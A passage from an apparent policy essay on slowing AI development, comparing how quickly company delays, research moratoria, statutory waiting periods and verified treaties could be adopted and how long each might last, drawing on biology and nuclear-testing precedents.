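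Pacing might also appeal to people who dislike regulation. Leicht points out that a government could slow progress without imposing strict safety standards on companies, and that slower progress gives defenders time to adapt. He thinks the worst outcome for the industry is a crackdown close to nationalisation, and that this is most likely if AI advances so fast that politicians panic.

### Measures for one year and for ten

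These cases suggest that a year is long enough for restraint that a few people can begin on their own authority. A company can postpone a training run or adopt a waiting period. Scientists can stop a class of experiments, and a president can attach conditions to federal money. A legislature can pass a narrow ban if it already agrees on the definition, as Britain's did. Rivals can set up a hotline or begin a joint count of data centres. A voluntary stop by all the leading AI companies might be nearly as quick, but competition law could obstruct it. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support.

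Rules that need an expert agency take somewhat longer. American biologists needed almost two years to get from their moratorium to federal guidelines, although the government cooperated and the problem was fairly simple. Congress might be able to establish a statutory waiting period on a similar schedule if it acted early in 2027. Building an agency that could reliably judge safety cases would probably take longer, because the science it would need doesn't exist yet.

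A verified treaty between rivals is the measure most likely to take ten years. Counting from the 2023 letter, a treaty that took as long as the test ban would arrive in mid-2032, and one that took as long as the Montreal Protocol would arrive in 2036. The deal in Plan A's scenario comes in 2029, sooner than either. These dates are rough, because governments could move faster if they were more frightened, and much of the delay in the 1950s came from technical disputes that people can start to settle now.

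Restraint that is adopted quickly also has to last until something stronger can replace it. The biologists' moratorium lasted seven months, until the Asilomar precautions replaced it. The nuclear moratorium lasted almost three years, but the negotiators had no treaty when it ended, and testing resumed on a larger scale. Anthropic's training delay could end in January 2027, the month the new Congress meets, so it will almost certainly be over before any federal law is ready. For restraint to last until then, Anthropic would have to extend the delay by many months, or other companies would have to adopt waiting periods much longer than 14 days.
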